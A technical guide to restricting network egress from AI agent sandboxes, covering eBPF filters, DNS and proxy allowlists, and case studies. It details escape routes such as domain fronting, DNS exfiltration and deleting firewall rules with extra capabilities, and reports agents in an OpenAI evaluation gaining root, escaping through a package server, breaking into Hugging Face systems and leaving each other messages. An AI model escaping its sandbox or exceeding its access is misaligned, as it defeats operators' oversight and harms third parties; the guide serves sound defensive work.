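| What rules can refer to | Paths, capabilities, types of socket | Labels on processes, files and ports | Directories, ports and signals, depending on the kernel | Whatever the hook and the program's maps provide |
| Commands started with `docker exec` | Covered | Covered | Covered only if they go through the launcher | Covered if the rule uses the cgroup |
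| Changing a running sandbox | Reload the profile | Reload the policy or relabel | Can only add restrictions | Update the map, unless the operator locked it at boot |
| What root needs to remove the rules | Policy administration rights | Policy administration rights | Impossible for a running process | eBPF privileges or access to the pins, unless other rules protect them |
| Main cost | Maintaining path rules on each host | Writing custom policy | Every command needs the launcher | Writing and maintaining kernel programs |
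| Best use | Limits within one container | Keeping many root sandboxes apart | Different limits for each command, or no control over the host | Rules that the other three cannot express |

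## Giving each sandbox its own network filter

The Python agent can still connect to servers other than the package mirror. Seccomp can't read addresses, Landlock's network rules cover only ports, and AppArmor's address rules depend on kernel support. The host's firewall can check addresses, but a host-wide rule that allows traffic to 10.20.0.5 allows it from every sandbox. To treat two sandboxes differently, the filter has to identify which one sent each packet.

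GitHub had the same problem on its own servers. Its engineers wanted to check that deployment scripts would still work if github.com went down. They couldn't block the site for a whole machine, because the machines kept serving customers during a deployment. So they attached eBPF programs to a cgroup to filter network traffic from only that group of processes.

### What can identify a sandbox

A source IP address is a weak way for a host firewall to identify a sandbox. Docker normally gives each container its own address, but root can use CAP_NET_RAW to forge the address on a packet, and Docker may give a stopped container's address to the next one. Three kernel objects identify a sandbox more reliably.

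| Identity | What root in the sandbox could change | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cgroup | With a writable cgroup mount, root could create groups below its own. To leave its group, it would need write access higher up. | A rule for one exact cgroup misses the groups below it |
| Network namespace | With CAP_SYS_ADMIN, root could create a new namespace, which starts with no outside connection, or join another one it can reach. | Containers in one Kubernetes pod share a namespace, as do all containers that use the host's network |
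| Virtual interface | With CAP_NET_ADMIN, root could change the addresses and routes at its own end, but nothing at the host's end. | Containers on the host's network have no interface of their own |

Docker's default settings prevent all of these changes, since root has neither capability and the cgroup mount is read-only.

When a process creates a socket, the kernel records a cgroup for it and uses that record to decide which cgroup's network programs to run, even if the process later moves to another cgroup. *bpf, cgroups*, the description of a Linux kernel fix, reports an old fault in this lookup. If a host used the network-tagging features of cgroup version 1, version 2 fell back to the root cgroup. Programs attached to a sandbox's own cgroup then didn't run for its sockets, and nothing reported an error, so sandbox hosts should use version 2 only.

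### Checking the destination at connection

The first eBPF hook runs when a process in the cgroup calls `connect`. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* lists what the program receives, including the destination address and port and the socket's protocol. Unlike a seccomp filter, the program reads the kernel's own copy of the address and also runs for connections requested through io_uring. If the program returns 0, the agent immediately gets the error "Operation not permitted".

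The program can also redirect a connection by overwriting its destination. In eBPF Docs' example, software that connects to port 60000 at 1.2.3.4 reaches port 60123 on its own machine instead. When the software looks up the remote address, a second program returns the original one, which hides the redirect. An operator can use the same method to send an agent's connections to a proxy.

This hook doesn't cover datagrams sent without a connection, or raw packets. It also misses replies on incoming connections, so if the agent runs a server and another machine connects to it, data can leave the sandbox in the replies. Wisehart lists `accept`, the call that takes incoming connections, among BpfJailer's finished and planned network controls.

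### Checking datagrams

With UDP, a program can name a new destination for every datagram and never call `connect`, so a second hook checks those destinations. Ignatov (2018), in *bpf*, proposed it for unconnected UDP only, because the connection hook has already checked the destination of a connected socket. Skipping connected sockets also avoids slowing their datagrams.

The program can refuse a datagram or redirect it by changing the address. An operator needs both hooks, because with only the connection hook, the agent could still send data to any address in separate datagrams. Each hook has separate IPv4 and IPv6 versions, and if the operator leaves one out, the traffic it would have checked goes unchecked.

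### Checking packets as they leave the cgroup

A third type of program runs on every IP packet that the cgroup's processes send or receive. It reads the packet's headers, so one program can handle both IPv4 and IPv6. It also covers replies and connections that were already open when the operator attached it. eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SKB* says these programs can filter packets but not modify them, so they can't redirect traffic.

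Dropping packets is also a less helpful way to refuse a connection. TCP treats the packet as lost and keeps resending it. With Linux's default settings, the attempt hangs for about two minutes before it fails, and the agent may conclude that the server is down.

The hook misses packets that a process builds itself and passes directly to the network interface through a packet socket. Dropping CAP_NET_RAW prevents this.

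### Filtering at the host end of the interface

A container's network interface is usually one end of a veth pair, which acts as a virtual cable between the container and the host. The host can run an eBPF program at its end through tc, the kernel's traffic control system. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_SCHED_CLS*, such a program can drop packets or redirect them to another interface.

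Every packet that crosses the pair passes through this program, including those from packet sockets, but traffic that stays inside the sandbox does not. The program cannot identify the process that sent a packet, and it needs a second table that links each interface to a sandbox.

A packet leaving the sandbox arrives at the host's end of the veth pair, so the program belongs on the ingress side there. A filter on the egress side would check packets going to the sandbox instead. When a large packet is split into fragments, only the first contains the port number, so the simplest safe policy is to drop fragments and anything else the program can't parse, except the ARP messages that the veth pair needs to find its neighbour.

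Several programs attached to the same interface may also conflict. Slides from the 2022 Linux Plumbers Conference about Cilium, a networking system for Kubernetes, warn operators about changing its priority. If another program runs first and accepts the packet, the kernel never runs Cilium's filter. Linux 6.6 added tcx, a newer way to attach programs. Red Hat's *Understanding the eBPF networking features in RHEL 9* says tcx lets an application keep ownership of the program it attached.

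Linux 6.7 added netkit, a replacement for veth pairs designed for containers. *netkit, bpf* (Borkmann, 2023) explains that only the primary device, which normally stays on the host, can manage the BPF programs at either end. Root in the container gets an error if it tries to remove them, even if it controls its own interface. The operator can create the pair with a `blackhole` policy, which drops all traffic until a program allows it. A veth pair without a program passes all traffic, so netkit is the better choice where the host's software supports it.

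For an ordinary Docker sandbox, the program at the host end should be the main protection, because it covers the most kinds of traffic and root in the sandbox has no access to it. The connection and datagram hooks are worth adding because they return errors immediately and their log entries can identify the process. The cgroup packet hook matters most when a sandbox must use the host's network and so has no interface of its own.

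### Why a firewall inside the sandbox is weaker

Each network namespace also has its own ordinary firewall, which administrators configure with nftables or iptables. Root can change the firewall's rules if it has CAP_NET_ADMIN over the namespace. Docker doesn't grant that capability by default, so a firewall inside the sandbox can restrict root unless someone adds the capability.

Operators add this capability for VPN software and network tests. Some container images also require it so that a startup script can install the firewall. If the agent's commands later run as root with the same capability, the agent can delete the firewall rules. Installing the rules from the host avoids this problem because the container never needs the capability.

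Scarab-Runtime's *Sandboxing Overview* describes an agent runtime that puts nftables rules in each agent's namespace. A trusted daemon generates the rules from the agent's manifest, and the overview says an agent cannot modify its own profiles. For the firewall, this is true only if the agent's processes lack CAP_NET_ADMIN. The overview lists nftables as the only layer that restricts destinations, so nothing else would stop a connection if the rules were removed. A program at the host end of the interface would be a useful second check.

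### A rule table for two sandboxes

Suppose two sandboxes share a host. Sandbox A runs the Python project and may reach the mirror at 10.20.0.5 on TCP port 443. Sandbox B tests a different program and may reach the databases in 10.30.7.0/24 on TCP port 5432, but not the mirror.

One eBPF map can hold the rules for both. It is a longest-prefix-match table, the type that routers use to find the most specific route. eBPF Docs' *Map type BPF_MAP_TYPE_LPM_TRIE* gives an example with entries for 10.0.0.0/8 and 10.0.10.0/24. Both entries match the address 10.0.10.200, and the lookup returns the value for the /24 because it is more specific.

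Here, each key is a 64-bit sandbox identifier followed by a 32-bit IPv4 address. A rule for a single address must match all 96 bits. A rule for a /24 network must match the identifier and the first 24 bits of the address, so its prefix length is 64 + 24 = 88.

| Prefix length | Sandbox | Address | Permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 8012 (A) | 10.20.0.5 | TCP port 443 |
| 72 | 8012 (A) | 127.0.0.0 | Everything, for local test servers |
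| 88 | 8047 (B) | 10.30.7.0 | TCP port 5432 |
| 72 | 8047 (B) | 127.0.0.0 | Everything, for local test servers |

The identifiers are cgroup IDs, which on a 64-bit host are the inode numbers of the cgroups' directories. The program for the IPv4 connection hook is short:

```c
struct rule_key {
    __u32 prefixlen;
    __u64 sandbox;
    __u32 addr;                       /* network byte order */
} __attribute__((packed));

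SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int sandbox_connect4(struct bpf_sock_addr *ctx)
{
    struct rule_key key = {
        .prefixlen = 96,
        .sandbox = bpf_get_current_ancestor_cgroup_id(2),
        .addr = ctx->user_ip4,
    };
    struct rule *r = bpf_map_lookup_elem(&egress_rules, &key);

    if (!r)
        return 0;                     /* no rule: refuse */
    if (r->protocol && r->protocol != ctx->protocol)
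        return 0;
    if (r->port && r->port != ctx->user_port)
        return 0;
    return 1;                         /* allow */
}
```

The number 2 is the depth of the sandbox's cgroup in the hierarchy, so a process in a cgroup below the sandbox's own gets the same identifier. A zero in a rule means any protocol or any port.

The lookup always uses the full length of 96 bits, as the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF_MAP_TYPE_LPM_TRIE* recommends, and the map finds the longest stored prefix that matches. The same page says that the map reads the most significant byte first. The address in `user_ip4` is already in that order, and the manager, the host program that fills the table, must write its addresses the same way. Without the `packed` attribute, a C compiler would insert four unused bytes before the identifier, and the map would read them as part of the key.

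Two mistakes in the table can be serious. If someone enters the /24 rule with length 24 instead of 88, the map compares only the first 24 bits of the identifier, and the rule can apply to every sandbox on the host. The manager should reject any length below 64. The map also returns only the most specific rule, so if B later gets a rule for port 80 at 10.30.7.9, the map returns that rule instead of the broader one and B can no longer reach the database at that address.

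### Five attempts, traced through the filter

The program on the datagram hook does the same lookup, and the programs on the IPv6 hooks deny by default. The program at the host end repeats the check on every packet.

1. **A connects to the mirror.** pip calls `connect` for 10.20.0.5 and port 443. The lookup finds A's first rule, the protocol and port match, and the program returns 1. The first packet reaches the host's end of the interface, where the other program finds the same rule and lets it through.
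2. **B connects to the mirror.** The address and port are the same, but the key starts with 8047. None of B's rules matches 10.20.0.5, so the program returns 0 and no packet leaves.
3. **A connects to a different package server.** The agent puts 203.0.113.9 on pip's command line, the case that neither the file rules nor the container's defaults could stop. A has no rule for that address, and pip reports that the operation is not permitted.
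4. **A sends a datagram to the mirror.** A client tries HTTP/3, which runs over UDP, on port 443. The datagram program finds A's rule for 10.20.0.5 but refuses because the rule permits only TCP. If the table held addresses and ports without protocols, the datagram would get through.
5. **A tries an IPv6 address.** The IPv4 program never runs. The IPv6 program refuses the connection because the table has no room for a 128-bit address.

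An operator who needs IPv6 can add a second table with 192-bit keys, where a rule for one address has length 192 and a rule for a /64 network has length 128.

### Addresses and sockets that filters often miss

The fifth attempt would succeed on a host with IPv6 access if the operator had attached only the IPv4 programs. Refusing all IPv6 connections can also block connections to IPv4 servers, because some software, including many Java programs, opens an IPv6 socket even for an IPv4 server and puts the IPv4 address inside an IPv6 one. The kernel runs the IPv6 connection hook for these attempts, so the program attached to that hook should detect the format, extract the last 32 bits and look them up in the IPv4 table. It should also allow `::1`, the IPv6 address for local servers.

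Another hook can refuse a socket when a process creates it. According to eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK*, a program attached to this hook can read the socket's family, type and protocol. The hook is suitable for blocking raw sockets, but using it to block every IPv6 socket would break the Java programs.

On a cloud machine, a process can often get temporary credentials for the machine's account by sending a request to the metadata service at 169.254.169.254. The table above blocks that address because no rule permits it, but a rule of length 64 would give a sandbox access to every address, including this one. The operator can add a rule for 169.254.0.0/16 that permits nothing, which takes precedence because it is longer, at 80. Some providers use addresses outside that range, such as 168.63.129.16 on Azure and 100.100.100.200 on Alibaba Cloud, and Amazon's service also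 has an IPv6 address. Because lists of these addresses go out of date, the machine's own account should have as few permissions as possible.

People often overlook the host as a destination. A container can usually reach it at the address of Docker's bridge, along with any service that listens on all of the host's interfaces. Firewall rules for forwarded traffic don't cover these packets because the host doesn't forward them, but the program at the host end of the interface does cover them.

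Local sockets need separate rules. If a container has its own network namespace, 127.0.0.1 reaches only servers in that container, so the table can permit it. If the container shares the host's network, that address reaches the host's local services, and the broad loopback rules would expose all of them.

UNIX sockets have no IP address, and Ignatov's code skips them. If someone mounts Docker's control socket in the sandbox, none of the filters above will apply to it. Martin KaFai Lau later merged kernel changes that added cgroup address hooks for UNIX sockets, but it is still safer not to mount the socket. Seccomp should continue to block the AF_VSOCK family, since the IP hooks don't cover it either.

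A program outside the sandbox can also pass an open network socket to a program inside, either through a UNIX socket or by starting a command that inherits it. The socket keeps the cgroup and network namespace in which the outside program created it, so its traffic doesn't cross the sandbox's interface. Helper programs should therefore pass data to the agent rather than open sockets.

### Connections and processes older than the rules

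Suppose the operator withdraws access to the mirror after pip finishes and before the tests begin. The connection hook blocks new connections but does not affect open ones, so a test program that inherited an open socket could keep using it. The packet hooks apply the new table to the next packet, unless the filter keeps its own list of approved connections. In that case, the manager must also remove the connection from the list. Where only the connection hook is available, the operator can close the old connections from the host or start the tests in a new container.

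According to the kernel documentation, updating an entry replaces it atomically, so a program never reads half of a rule. A change to several entries still takes effect one entry at a time. When the operator tightens a policy, the manager should delete permissions before adding new ones, even though some legitimate connections may fail for a moment.

An agent may also keep connections it made before the filter was in place. Tigera's *Why eBPF Is Useful for Watching and Sandboxing AI Agents*, from a company that sells Kubernetes security software, lists as an advantage that eBPF applies to agents that are already running. This is true of the agents' new connections. When a process moves into the sandbox's cgroup, its existing sockets stay associated with its old cgroup.

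It is safest to have the filter ready before the container's first process starts. On a host where systemd manages the cgroups, the operator can create a parent group called `sandboxes.slice`, attach the programs to it, and start each container with `--cgroup-parent=sandboxes.slice`. The kernel runs the parent's programs for every group below it. A new container has no rules in the table, so it has no network access until the manager adds some. If the parent group is removed, its programs are detached too, so the service that starts sandboxes should check that they are attached.

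A veth pair also passes all packets until the operator attaches a filter program to its host end. To attach the filter in time, the runtime can run a setup program after it creates the network and before it starts the agent.

### How Cilium and Tetragon do this

Few teams need to write these programs themselves. Cilium attaches eBPF programs to each pod's interface and also uses the connection hooks. According to the Linux Plumbers slides, Cilium creates the interface, moves one end into the pod and sets the pod's address and routes. It has since added support for netkit. In a December 2024 kernel change, Borkmann notes that Cilium forwards packets from netkit devices with eBPF instead of connecting the devices to a bridge.

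Cilium's rules refer to Kubernetes labels, so the operator doesn't have to manage cgroup IDs. This policy gives sandbox A its access to the mirror:

```yaml
apiVersion: cilium.io/v2
kind: CiliumNetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: sandbox-a-mirror
spec:
  endpointSelector:
    matchLabels:
      sandbox: a
  egress:
  - toCIDR:
    - 10.20.0.5/32
    toPorts:
    - ports:
      - port: "443"
        protocol: TCP
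```

Cilium looks up the destination address in a longest-prefix-match table to get an identity number, then looks for that number and the port in the pod's own policy. This lets many addresses share a rule. It is also why `toCIDR` doesn't match pods that Cilium manages, so if the mirror runs in the same cluster, the rule has to select it by label.

A pod has unrestricted egress until a policy applies to it. A policy for sandbox A doesn't restrict sandbox B, which needs its own. The syntax is easy to get wrong, because an egress section with one empty rule blocks all egress in a Cilium policy but permits all egress in a standard Kubernetes `NetworkPolicy`. A cluster for agents should have a default policy that blocks egress for every sandbox, including any that someone forgot to label.

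Tetragon works with processes rather than packets. Its policies can watch the kernel function that opens TCP connections, compare the destination with a list, and log the attempt or kill the process. The logs show which command tried to connect, which helps when an agent has started dozens of commands. Tetragon complements Cilium well but shouldn't replace it as the filter, because a policy on the TCP function doesn't cover UDP, and killing a process may come too late.

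GitHub's system is closer to the hand-built design above. According to *How GitHub uses eBPF to improve deployment safety*, daily.dev's summary of GitHub's post, the system uses both the address hooks and the packet hook, and its rollout took six months. It blocks listed domains and permits the rest. A blocklist is reasonable for finding accidental dependencies in a company's own scripts, but an agent that runs downloaded code needs an allowlist.

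### What the filtering costs

The connection hook runs once per connection, so a package installation that opens ten connections runs it ten times. A packet filter runs far more often. A 50-megabyte download arrives in roughly 35,000 ordinary packets, but an egress filter makes fewer checks than that because it checks only outgoing requests and acknowledgements, and the kernel often handles packets in batches. Each check is a table lookup and a few comparisons. The slowdown is probably too small to notice for an agent that spends most of its time waiting for a model or a compiler.

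Few measurements exist to support this. Tigera says the overhead is low enough for a whole fleet but gives no figures, and Meta gives none for BpfJailer. No independent benchmark seems to have measured per-sandbox egress filters on agent workloads. Published comparisons of Kubernetes networks don't isolate the overhead of filtering, because their results also include routing, encryption and load balancing.

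An operator who times the agent's work with and without the programs attached should include a test that opens thousands of short local connections. The connection hook also runs for connections to 127.0.0.1, and a slowdown would show up in that test first.

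## Domain names, proxies and the services on the allowlist

The address table in the previous section works because the package mirror has one fixed address. Suppose the operator wants the Python agent to install packages directly from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. The rule then has to use the domain name `pypi.org`, but the packet headers that an address filter checks contain only numbers.

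### Why an address is a poor substitute for a name

PyPI uses Fastly, a content delivery network that serves many organisations' websites from its own machines. Unrelated sites on such a network often share IP addresses, so a rule that permits PyPI's address can also permit an attacker's site on the same network.

The addresses also change. A program finds a site's address by sending the name to a DNS resolver, and the answer can depend on the resolver's location and the load on the site's servers. Large sites often set their answers to expire after a few minutes. If the operator copies today's answer into the table, installations may start failing next month for no visible reason.

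Nearly every site uses HTTPS, which encrypts requests with a protocol called TLS. A filter between the sandbox and the site can still see the address, the port and usually the site's name in the opening message. It can't see which page the agent requests, or whether the agent is downloading a package or uploading the contents of `/workspace`.

One website can also need several names. pip reads the index at `pypi.org` but downloads the packages themselves from `files.pythonhosted.org`.

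### Filling the address table from DNS answers

One remedy is to keep the address table and fill it automatically. The operator runs a DNS resolver and makes it the only one the sandbox can use.

1. pip asks for the address of `pypi.org`. The resolver checks the name against the sandbox's allowlist and refuses any name that isn't there.
2. The resolver looks up the name and adds each address to the sandbox's rules, for TCP port 443 only.
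3. It then sends the answer to pip. If it answered first, pip might try to connect before the rule existed.
4. When the answer expires, the manager removes the address, after a grace period for programs that keep old answers too long.

Cilium supports these rules under the name `toFQDNs`. The method adds little overhead and works for any protocol, including SSH and database connections. But the table still permits every site that shares an address with PyPI.

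Filtering only DNS lookups is much weaker than filtering addresses as well. AWS's *Network architecture* describes a setup for agents that combines a DNS firewall, which allows lookups only for listed domains, with a rule that permits only HTTPS traffic. AWS concedes that the DNS firewall does not prevent a program from connecting directly to a numeric address, which requires no DNS lookup.

On any network that the operator creates, Docker containers send their DNS lookups to Docker's resolver at 127.0.0.11. The earlier table permits loopback addresses, so the eBPF hooks let the lookup through, and Docker's resolver then forwards it from outside the sandbox's cgroup. The operator should use the `--dns` option to make Docker forward lookups to the filtering resolver, and check that an unlisted name fails to resolve. The AppArmor profile would also need a second `network` line, since lookups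 normally use UDP.

### Reading the server name

A TLS connection usually begins with a message that gives the site's name in plain text, so that a server hosting many sites can choose the right certificate. A filter can check that name against the allowlist and let the rest of the connection through without decrypting it. AWS Network Firewall, Amazon's filter for cloud networks, uses this name to filter HTTPS traffic. HKU SPACE's *Control which domains your AI agents can access* (2026), a copy of an Amazon article, presents the firewall as a way to limit agents to chosen domains.

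A proxy can get the domain name more directly. A program configured to use the proxy requests a connection to `pypi.org` on port 443, and the proxy looks up the address and makes the connection. The sandbox then needs no DNS.

This check adds little overhead because the sandbox needs no new certificates and the filter decides only once per connection. However, an eBPF program that examines packets one at a time is poorly suited to it, because newer encryption methods have made the opening message too large for a single packet.

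The main weakness is that the program in the sandbox writes the name that the filter checks. It can give a permitted name in the opening message and ask for a different site inside the encrypted part, a practice called domain fronting. Several large networks refuse such requests, but an operator can't count on every network to refuse them. The filter should at least look up the name itself and connect to the result, ignoring any address the program supplied. Otherwise a program could put PyPI's name on a connection to an unrelated server.

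Encrypted Client Hello, a newer extension to TLS, hides the site's name and shows only a general name belonging to the network. An allowlist blocks these connections unless someone adds the general name to it.

Even when a domain name matches the real destination, it doesn't show what the request sends or retrieves. If the allowlist contains a site where anyone can publish files, the agent can read instructions that a stranger put there or upload the project to a stranger's account.

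### Decrypting the traffic

A decrypting proxy can check the whole request. It presents its own certificate for `pypi.org`, decrypts what pip sends, compares the site, method and path with its rules, and opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. According to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, the operator has to run this proxy outside the agent's container, add its certificate authority to the agent's list of trusted authorities, and route the traffic to it.

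Most of the work in decrypting traffic is managing certificates. Java and some Python libraries keep their own lists of trusted authorities, so changing the system's list may not be enough. Programs that accept only one particular certificate will fail until the operator exempts them from decryption, and their traffic then gets only the weaker check on the server name.

The proxy also becomes a valuable target. Passwords and source code pass through it in plain text, and anyone who steals its signing key can impersonate any site to every machine that trusts the key. The operator should create a signing key only for the sandboxes and never install the matching CA certificate on developers' computers.

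The table compares the three methods on five attempts by the Python agent. It assumes that the agent has no other route out, and that the decrypting proxy checks whether the site's name inside the encryption matches the one outside.

| Attempt | Addresses from DNS | Server name | Decrypting proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download a package from PyPI | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Connect to a server at an unlisted address | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
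| Connect to another site at PyPI's address, under its own name | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |
| Use PyPI's name to reach another site on the same network | Permits | Permits | Refuses |
| Upload files to a permitted site | Permits | Permits | Refuses if the rules allow only downloads |

Even when a proxy decrypts traffic, it cannot reliably distinguish ordinary use from a permitted request that carries project data in a search query or file name. For a mirror on the operator's own network, an address rule and a well-configured server are simpler than decryption. Decryption is worth the added complexity when the agent needs only part of a large public service, such as one repository on a site that hosts millions.

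### Anthropic's runtime and vArmor's proxy

A proxy can filter only the traffic that reaches it. Operators usually direct programs to a proxy by setting the environment variables `HTTP_PROXY` and `HTTPS_PROXY`, but programs may ignore them. Anthropic notes that curl, pip, npm and git follow these variables, while the `fetch()` function in Node.js ignores them by default. In Node.js 24 and later, the operator can make `fetch()` follow them by setting `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`.

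Anthropic's sandbox runtime, an open-source tool that works without containers, makes its built-in proxy the only route to outside hosts. On Linux, it uses bubblewrap to restrict file access and runs the agent's commands in their own network namespace. The proxy carries their traffic and permits only the domains in a configuration file. A program that ignores the proxy variables can't bypass this allowlist, because its connections to outside hosts fail. An operator may need to fix the program's settings before it can connect.

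By default, the runtime's proxy relies on the hostname the program supplies and does not decrypt traffic. Anthropic warns that sandboxed code may therefore be able to use domain fronting to reach hosts outside the allowlist, and recommends a decrypting proxy where that matters.

Docker can provide the same arrangement. Anthropic's example starts a container with `--network none`, so direct outside connections and DNS lookups fail, and mounts a UNIX socket that leads to a proxy on the host. A small relay inside the container can forward a local port to the socket for programs that expect an ordinary proxy address. The Python project's AppArmor profile would need a line that permits reading and writing the socket file.

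This setup also restricts root, as long as the container lacks CAP_NET_ADMIN and CAP_SYS_ADMIN. As warned earlier, the IP filters don't check UNIX sockets, but here the operator can use that gap safely because the program at the other end of the socket only applies the allowlist.

Before using vArmor's network proxy for agents that run as root, operators should check where the proxy runs and what sends traffic to it. Kubernetes proxies often run in a second container in the agent's pod. The two containers share a network namespace, and firewall rules there redirect the agent's connections to the proxy. An agent running as root can delete those rules if it has CAP_NET_ADMIN.

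Many such systems use the proxy's user ID to exempt its own traffic, so root with CAP_SETUID can gain the same exemption by switching to that ID. A rule outside the pod that allows only the proxy's permitted destinations would limit the damage. A proxy outside the pod, with a host-side filter that blocks every other route, avoids both problems.

### OpenShell's broker and supervisor

In 2026, NVIDIA changed where OpenShell makes its decisions. In the design described in NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works*, the supervisor ran inside every sandbox, started the agent as a restricted child process, and sent the agent's traffic through a proxy that checked the destination, port and calling program. In July, Red Hat pointed out that the proxy and supervisor shared a kernel with the agent, so an attack on the kernel could corrupt their enforcement.

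The September release divides the work. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents*, each sandbox now has a supervisor paired with it. Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, describe the two parts and how a connection passes between them:

1. The agent runs as the child of a broker, a small process without privileges. When the agent makes a socket call, seccomp stops the call and the broker forwards it to the supervisor.
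2. The supervisor runs separately, for instance in a second container. It checks the request against the policy.
3. If the policy permits the connection, the supervisor opens it, adds any credentials and relays the data in both directions.

An outer fence denies the sandbox every network path except the channel to its supervisor, so the address rules hold even if the broker can't be trusted. If the agent took control of the broker, or found a kind of request that seccomp missed, it could still only request connections from the supervisor. It might be able to misreport which program made the request, so rules that depend on the calling program are weaker than rules about the destination.

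NVIDIA says the supervisor can also inspect configured HTTP, GraphQL and Model Context Protocol traffic, allowing reads from a service while blocking writes to it. (The Model Context Protocol is a standard way to connect models to tools.) Telling reads from writes requires a parser for each protocol. In GraphQL, for example, both typically go to the same path with the same HTTP method, and only the request body distinguishes them.

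The supervisor keeps the real credentials outside the workload and inserts them into requests only after its checks pass. An agent that prints all its environment variables cannot leak a real key. It can still use the key's permissions by sending requests through the supervisor, so the key should allow as little as possible.

Two tests offer some evidence. Red Hat ran a command that tried to send secrets to an unlisted server from three otherwise identical pods. OpenShell blocked the connection in the two pods that had it, and the pod without it leaked the data. Red Hat ran the command directly, so the result did not depend on a model refusing to help. But this was one plain attempt to reach a forbidden destination, which any working allowlist should block.

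Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* describes a more demanding experiment, run by NVIDIA itself. Agents spent ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions trying to get write access to a protected GitHub repository. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that contained write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository. The sessions totaled only nine hours, and NVIDIA was testing its own product, but the one mistake is still a good argument for putting a fixed check behind any model that approves permissions.

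### The DNS channel in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore

Operators tend to treat DNS as basic infrastructure and leave it open when they block all other network traffic. Amazon did this in Bedrock AgentCore's Code Interpreter, a cloud service that runs code for agents.

The service has three network modes. Public mode gives the code full internet access. VPC mode places it in the customer's own private cloud network, where the customer sets the rules. Sandbox mode provides what AWS calls "limited external network access" and lets the code reach Amazon's S3 storage. Amazon had earlier advertised sandbox mode as completely isolated, according to the security company BeyondTrust (2026).

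Although the environment reported that network access was disabled, BeyondTrust found that code in sandbox mode could still look up public DNS names. These lookups were enough to send commands in and data out. The data an attacker could take depended on the role the customer had given the interpreter. A default role from Amazon's starter toolkit could read every S3 bucket and stored secret in the account.

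BeyondTrust reported the problem on 1 September 2025. Amazon deployed a fix in November, withdrew it the same month, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It said the service worked as intended, because the code needs DNS to find S3. Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms* quotes advice to move critical workloads to VPC mode. BeyondTrust published its findings in March 2026, and Amazon closed this channel in sandbox mode the following month.

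Amazon had a real reason, but code that uses just S3 needs to resolve only a few of Amazon's own domain names. A resolver with an allowlist would have kept S3 working without forwarding other lookups.

VPC mode needs such a resolver too. Gębala (2026) reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that, on 26 April, VPC mode still let DNS lookups out unless the customer had added Amazon's DNS firewall. This is one self-published test, but the result fits with VPC mode making the customer responsible for the rules. The recommended setting is therefore VPC mode with a DNS firewall that permits only the names the code needs, and a role that can read only the data the task needs.

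The interpreter ran each session in its own small virtual machine, but that made no difference here because a separate kernel doesn't restrict which messages can leave the virtual machine.

The simplest setup for the Python project has no DNS in the sandbox. With the mirror, one line in `/etc/hosts` is enough. With a proxy, the proxy does the lookups, and it should check each name against the allowlist before looking it up. Otherwise, even refused requests cause lookups to outside servers. Wildcard entries such as `*.example.com` are also risky, because they let the agent choose part of a name that somebody else's server receives.

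In September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering and reached an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. Digital Trends' *Nvidia has a fix for rogue AI agents* reports that OpenAI paused tool use by its most capable models to close gaps in its network restrictions.

### How a package service became the way out

OpenAI's research environment in mid-2026 resembled the Python example. Agents ran in isolated containers and could not contact public package registries. When a task needed packages, the agents used internal mirrors, including a copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package server. Many workloads shared one Artifactory credential.

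Agents in a cybersecurity evaluation got out through that server. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the evaluation to measure what the models could do. According to OpenAI's incident report, agents first reached the public internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. The next day, an agent that had gained root on the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's outbound filter blocked the attempt, and the agent then connected through Artifactory.

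Between 11 and 13 July, agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently because they expected to find material for their evaluation tasks there. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to the break-in a day later.

The filter blocked a destination that wasn't on the allowlist. But the rule that permitted Artifactory gave the agents access to a large program with its own bugs, stored data and internet connection. In practice, agents in a sandbox can reach anything they can get a permitted service to reach for them, even if the filter blocks direct access.

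These agents were unusually good at hacking and had been set a hacking task, but agents with ordinary tasks may also attack a package server. On 8 May, an agent with an ordinary spreadsheet task couldn't open some linked files and tried to reach them by attacking Artifactory. The attempt failed, but by 26 May other agents had gained internet access that way. Agents had also begun leaving messages for each other on the server. They didn't need to exploit a flaw to do this, because the shared credential let them write files.

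On 27 June, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the vulnerable parts of Artifactory and limited the types of request agents could make, but the agents found a different flaw two days later.

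NVIDIA told Reuters that its new platform could have prevented the break-in, according to Digital Trends. That claim is hard to assess. A supervisor that permitted only ordinary downloads might have blocked the requests that made the break-in possible, but OpenAI had already restricted request types, apparently not tightly enough. Nobody seems to have published a test of OpenShell in front of a vulnerable package server.

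### Running a service that agents can reach

The operator of the mirror at 10.20.0.5, so far the one safe entry in the table, should treat it as a server exposed to an attacker and install security updates as quickly as on a public website. The operator should also keep a separate copy for the agents, because if developers' computers install from the same mirror, an agent that takes it over could give them altered packages.

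The mirror's own egress matters most, because it determines what an agent gains by taking over the mirror. A mirror that fetches missing packages on demand needs an internet connection, and it sends an outside server names that the agent chose. A mirror can instead have no outgoing access, while a separate job that the agents can't contact downloads approved packages and copies them in. The agent then has to wait when it needs a package that nobody approved, which is a real drawback for open-ended tasks. If that is too restrictive, the mirror can fetch through its own proxy, limited to `pypi.org` and `files.pythonhosted.org`.

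pip only reads and can install from a directory of static files, so the mirror can be a plain web server that accepts only GET and HEAD requests and has no upload or administration features. Leaving those features out is safer than blocking their paths. Because the server stores nothing for agents, they also can't leave messages in files on it.

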